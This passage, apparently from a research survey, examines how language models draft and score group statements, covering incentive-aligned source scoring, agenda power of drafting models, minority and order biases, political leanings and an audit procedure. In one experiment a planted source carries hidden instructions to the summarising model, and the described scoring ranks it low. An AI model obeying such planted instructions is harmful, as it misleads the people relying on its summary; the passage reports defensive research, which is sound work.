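Hao and Duan instead multiply each worker's weight by 1 − α · (error)² after every round, where α controls how fast the weights change. For the worker who believes 60%, the expected squared error is 0.24 after an honest report and 0.28 after a report of 80%, so honesty keeps the weight higher. They prove that, over T rounds with N workers, the platform's total squared error exceeds that of the most accurate worker by at most

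3 · √( T · ln N / 2 ).

With ten workers, this is 0.32 per round over 100 rounds and 0.03 over 10,000. Always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25 per round, so the guarantee is of little use until after many rounds. Taking the median of the reports is also truthful, but its excess error can grow in proportion to the number of rounds because it doesn't give more weight to workers who have been more accurate.

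The proof assumes that workers want a high weight in absolute terms. But a worker's influence depends on its share of the total weight, which grows most when the worker is right and the others are wrong. If ten others with equal weights all report 90%, and α has the value Hao and Duan recommend for 100 rounds, a worker whose true belief is 50% would maximise its expected share in the next round by reporting about 47.5%.

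The method could help a group check the facts in a statement, but no sensor can establish whether the voting age should be 16. The method also can't determine how much each person's opinion should count.

### Scoring sources against one another

Web pages that supply material for AI summaries have something to gain from distorting it, and a search service can't check every claim. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, reward honest sources by including them in the summary. Their system works as follows:

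1. Split the sources into two random halves, and have a model summarise each half.
2. Break each summary into separate claims.
3. Have a model record whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.
4. Score each source on the claims from the other half, so that it can't influence its own test.
5. Write the final summary using only sources that score above a threshold.

A source's score is how often it agrees with other sources on the same claim, minus how often its position on one claim matches another source's position on a different claim. Suppose half the claims are true and every source judges each claim correctly 90% of the time. Two sources then agree on the same claim 82% of the time and match on different claims 50% of the time, so each scores 0.32. A source that supports every claim scores zero, because it matches the others half the time in both cases. A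 source that reverses a quarter of its positions scores 0.16.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough claims, a source does better by researching and reporting honestly than by reporting without research. Honest research is also at least approximately as good for the source as any lie that changes a substantial share of its positions. For the sources in the example, and lies that change a quarter of their positions, the formula requires about 2,100 claims to keep the possible gain from lying below 10% of the value of being included. The proof also assumes that sources are informative on average and make independent errors. Errors are not independent when, for example, several pages copy the same false press release and so appear to confirm one another.

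The experiments used two sets of questions. For each question, a model wrote four reliable sources, one brief but correct source, one plausible false source and one containing instructions to the summarising model. The table shows how often the summary gave the right answer.

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Prompt asking for majority claims only | 27.5% | 30.2% |
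| Claims that most sources support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Scoring and filtering sources | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The gains are large, but the four reliable sources were paraphrases of the same reference answer, so they agreed much more closely than independent web pages would. In another test, an honest source's score fell steadily as the experimenters reversed more of its positions. This kind of lie therefore doesn't raise a source's score, though they didn't search for the lie that would help it most. The scoring also worked when four extra sources contradicted every claim. Those sources scored close to zero, whereas a simple majority score rewarded them and ranked the source with hidden instructions above the truthful ones.

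Each query cost about seven cents. The method can also lose valuable information, because a source gets no credit for a true claim that no other source addresses.

The same scoring would be harmful if a group used it to summarise opinions. Suppose 70 of 100 people take one side on every claim and 30 take the other, and the majority supports half of the claims. Each member of the majority would score about 0.20 and each member of the minority about −0.21. Any threshold above zero would remove the entire minority from the summary, even though everyone had been honest.

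## Testing whether the generating model tilts the result

Whoever writes the options for a vote can influence the result without voting. Political scientists call this agenda power. When a language model drafts a group's statement, much of this power passes to the model and to the people who choose and prompt it.

### How the drafts determine the winner

Suppose five parents need a joint statement on phones at school, and a model writes drafts A to D. The table shows how much each parent likes each text, out of 10. The model never wrote the text in the last row.

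| Statement | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Parent 3 | Parent 4 | Parent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Ban phones all day | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B: Ban phones in lessons | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| C: Let each teacher decide | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| D: Have no rule | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| E: Lock phones away, but provide a line for urgent calls | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Draft B beats each of the other three drafts by a majority, so the Schulze method picks it. No group can veto it under the rule that Chooi and colleagues propose. Yet all five parents would prefer E, which the ballots don't show because the parents haven't seen E and so couldn't rank it.

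The choice of drafts also matters when no perfect compromise exists. If the model had written only A, C and D, C would have won. If it had written only A and D, A would have won, although a majority prefers B to A. The parents' preferences and the voting rule are the same in every case.

Writing more drafts helps if the model is reasonably likely to produce the missing text. The Habermas Machine writes 64 drafts in each round. If a model writes something like E once in 20 drafts, a set of four drafts lacks it 81% of the time, and a set of 64 lacks it only 4% of the time. But if the model writes E once in 1,000 drafts, a set of 64 still lacks it 94% of the time. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may feel poorly represented by the available drafts, because the original system only prevented exact duplicates.

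A tilted model can also weaken the minority veto that Chooi and colleagues propose, which lets 30% of the group block a statement if they prefer more than 70% of the model's drafts to it. If a statement leaves out their main concern and they prefer any draft that mentions it, they can block the statement when 80% of the drafts mention the concern, but not when only 60% do. Chooi and colleagues therefore require a distribution of drafts that voters find broadly acceptable. They suggest using a base model, which hasn't had the training that turns it into an assistant, or asking the model to write from the viewpoints of randomly drawn voters.

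### Minority opinions in summaries

The largest test of whether models neglect minority opinions is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). It collected 300 opinions from US residents on each of ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. A smaller model, trained on ratings by 3,600 other people, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. For two questions, the researchers repeated the test with 1,000 new opinions.

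| Minority group | Question | Opinions | Shortfall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who thought most Americans disagreed with them | Tariffs | 1,000 | Up to 0.08 |
| People who thought most Americans disagreed with them | How AI has changed your life | 1,000 | About 0.02 |
| Opinions that software flagged as unusual | Tariffs | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| Opinions that software flagged as unusual | How AI has changed your life | 1,000 | 0.04 |
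| Opinions that software flagged as unusual | All ten | 300 | 0.036 |
| Random selection, for comparison | All ten | 300 | 0.001 |

A shortfall of 0.036 corresponds to about 0.3 points on the human raters' five-point scale. The shortfall is small but consistent, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040 across the 18 models.

It's less clear that the shortfall is unfair. One of the unusual opinions came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and a good summary of 300 opinions might well leave that out. The software searched for unusual opinions within each side of the tariff debate, so it didn't measure whether summaries neglected the smaller side. The study also had no human-written summaries for comparison. The scoring model's ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.5, so it may give unusual opinions low scores whatever the summary contains.

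In the Habermas Machine trials, by contrast, minority opinions had at least their proportional weight on average. But the groups were small, so a designer can't assume the result would hold for a plain summary of 1,000 opinions.

### The order of opinions

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, found large order effects. They had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model extracted what each summary reported about each speaker, and they measured how closely this matched the original speech. Their regression implies the following scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

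| Model and method | First speakers | Middle speakers | Last speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, whole debate at once | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5, whole debate at once | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4, whole debate at once | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Phi-4 favoured the last speakers in the same debates, which can't be explained by early speakers having more important things to say, even if they sometimes did. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't reduce the order effect, but having them work in stages did. In the most effective version, the model first summarised each speech separately, then combined the issues, positions, arguments and proposals by type, and finally wrote the overall summary.

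Two other studies found no clear order effect. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* looked for one in summaries that two models wrote of 500 and 1,000 opinions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) nevertheless cites that study as evidence that order matters. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tried four orderings of news articles with 13 models and found no significant difference.

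The risk may be greater when similar opinions are grouped together. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes earlier research in which summaries of tweets sorted by dialect could favour whichever group came first. Shuffling the opinions before each draft takes almost no effort and prevents any one group from always having the best position.

### The choice of writer and prompt

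*Habermolt* compared ten ways of writing a statement from the same opinions, using ten discussions on its platform. Two language models judged whether each participant's AI representative would prefer the resulting statement to one that a single model wrote with a basic prompt. The table shows how often they said yes, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the two statements was reversed.

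| Method | Judge: GPT-5.4-mini | Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives write and rank drafts, Schulze method | 62% | 93% |
| Same drafts and rankings, different counting method | 57% | 88% |
| One model writes 15 drafts, representatives rank them | 24% | 36% |
| One model writes one statement, prompt asks for specifics | 26% | 87% |

The source of the drafts mattered far more than how the votes were counted. But the representatives had written and ranked their drafts over several weeks, while the other methods ran only once. Another set of drafts, each based on one representative's opinion, did about as badly as the 15 centrally written ones. The advantage of the representatives' drafts may therefore come from the longer process rather than from who wrote them.

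Two models scored how usable each statement would be to a policymaker. Asking for specifics raised the average score from 1.8 to 3.9 out of 5 with one judge and from 1.4 to 2.9 with the other. Their verdicts on whether the specific statement was more representative conflicted completely, which is a good reason not to rely on a single model's verdict.

A model can also influence the result before anyone drafts a statement. When *Habermolt*'s representatives wrote opinions from their memory of their users, the opinions were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Representatives that users ran themselves, presumably with a wider range of models, produced opinions that were just as alike.

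### Political leanings

A model's answers to a political questionnaire are a poor guide to how it will treat a particular issue. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested 66 models on a Swiss voting questionnaire and nine leading ones on 48 real referendums. The models leaned left on the questionnaire but were mostly centrist on the referendums, and a model's position on one did not predict its position on the other. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums, which suggests a preference for the status quo. A group that wants change might object to that preference as much as to a partisan one.

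Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues collected 148,302 responses from six models to writing tasks about Swedish policy (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences in their distance from each party weren't statistically significant. Their leanings varied by issue and task.

Summaries do show some political leanings. Cunningham and colleagues found that summaries represented left-of-centre parties more accurately, mainly because the summaries left out more of what other speakers had said. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked four models for neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist news outlets. For all four, the better summaries were closer to left-leaning coverage of the same events, though this could also be because the centrist reports were already closer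 to that coverage. Huang and colleagues gave models articles from the left, centre and right on each event, and found that the summaries gave too little space to the centre. Prompts meant to reduce bias worked for only some models.

There is much less evidence about consensus statements. The Habermas Machine's developers checked whether bias in its statements had unfairly shifted participants' views and found no statistical relationship. That result applies to one specially trained model from 2022.

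### Does the model or the organiser set the agenda?

Blair and Larson argue that earlier methods give the model a new form of agenda control, because nobody can see which trade-offs it makes or which parts of people's opinions it emphasises. They also give the main counterargument, that people who write in their own words aren't limited to a list drawn up by the organisers. In the phone example, an organiser could have left out E as easily as the model did, but a parent could have suggested it in an opinion or critique.

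The Habermas Machine trials partly support the second argument. Participants usually preferred statements revised in response to their critiques, so they could influence the options after the first vote. But because the trials compared the machine with human mediators, not with a preset list, they don't show how much control participants gained.

The *Habermolt* comparison supports Blair and Larson's concern that the source of the drafts can change the outcome. It doesn't show that models push groups in a consistent political direction, and the other research on political leanings has mixed results. Blair and Larson's own method also leaves the model with some agenda power, because a reference model proposes the tokens and the resulting tree may not contain the best statement.

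Organisers still have a good deal of control because they choose the question, the model and the prompt. In PROSE, Boehmer and colleagues ask the model for "a single, clear stance" and tell it not to list several viewpoints. That makes sense for a slate, where other statements can express other views. But in a procedure that produces only one statement, the same prompt would discourage the model from describing a disagreement honestly.

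### A practical audit

An organiser should first repeat the procedure several times with nothing changed, to see how much the result varies by chance, and then change the writing model, the prompt and the order of opinions, one at a time. It helps to choose a specific outcome to compare in advance, such as whether the winning statement supports an all-day ban. With 20 runs of each version, a difference of up to about 30 percentage points could be due to chance, and with 100 runs, up to about 14. People can't rank drafts from hundreds of runs, so a model has to predict their rankings, and the organiser should use the same predictor throughout. Reruns can reveal that a result depends on one model or prompt, but not a bias that all the models share, such as the shortfall for unusual opinions, which appeared in all 18 models tested.

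**Human-written drafts.** People from each side of the issue can write drafts, which go on the same ballot without any indication of who wrote them. If these drafts often win, the model is missing texts that people want. In the phone example, E would have been on the ballot if one parent had thought of it and written it down. This check can't find a compromise that nobody thought of, and a human draft may lose only because it is less polished. Editing all drafts to a similar length and style makes the comparison fairer, if the writers confirm that the meaning hasn't changed.

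Organisers can record which side people are on beforehand, then ask everyone how far they agree with the final statement and whether it includes their view. They should report the answers separately for each side, because a high average can hide a dissatisfied minority. With 30 people in the minority, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so small groups need to pool their results. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a good example, a process for Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in which all participants rated and ranked every final statement and AI played no part in counting the votes. Such a vote can show that the minority rejects a statement, but it can't show whether a better one was left off the ballot.

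Inviting people to correct the system isn't enough, since only 8 of 91 *Habermolt* users had ever revised an opinion that their representative submitted. Model judges are also a poor substitute for human ones. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the correlation between general-purpose models' ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models choose between pairs of summaries, then choose again with the order swapped. Depending on the model, the judge reversed its verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs by picking the same position both times.

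The organiser should publish the rejected drafts with the prompts, model versions and predicted rankings. Outsiders can then check whether the drafts were nearly identical, whether they all left out the same concern, and whether the predictor eliminated a draft that participants would have liked. Small groups may need to remove details that identify someone. Even a complete set of drafts contains only what the model wrote, so readers also need the participants' original opinions, published with their consent, to notice a proposal that every draft left out.
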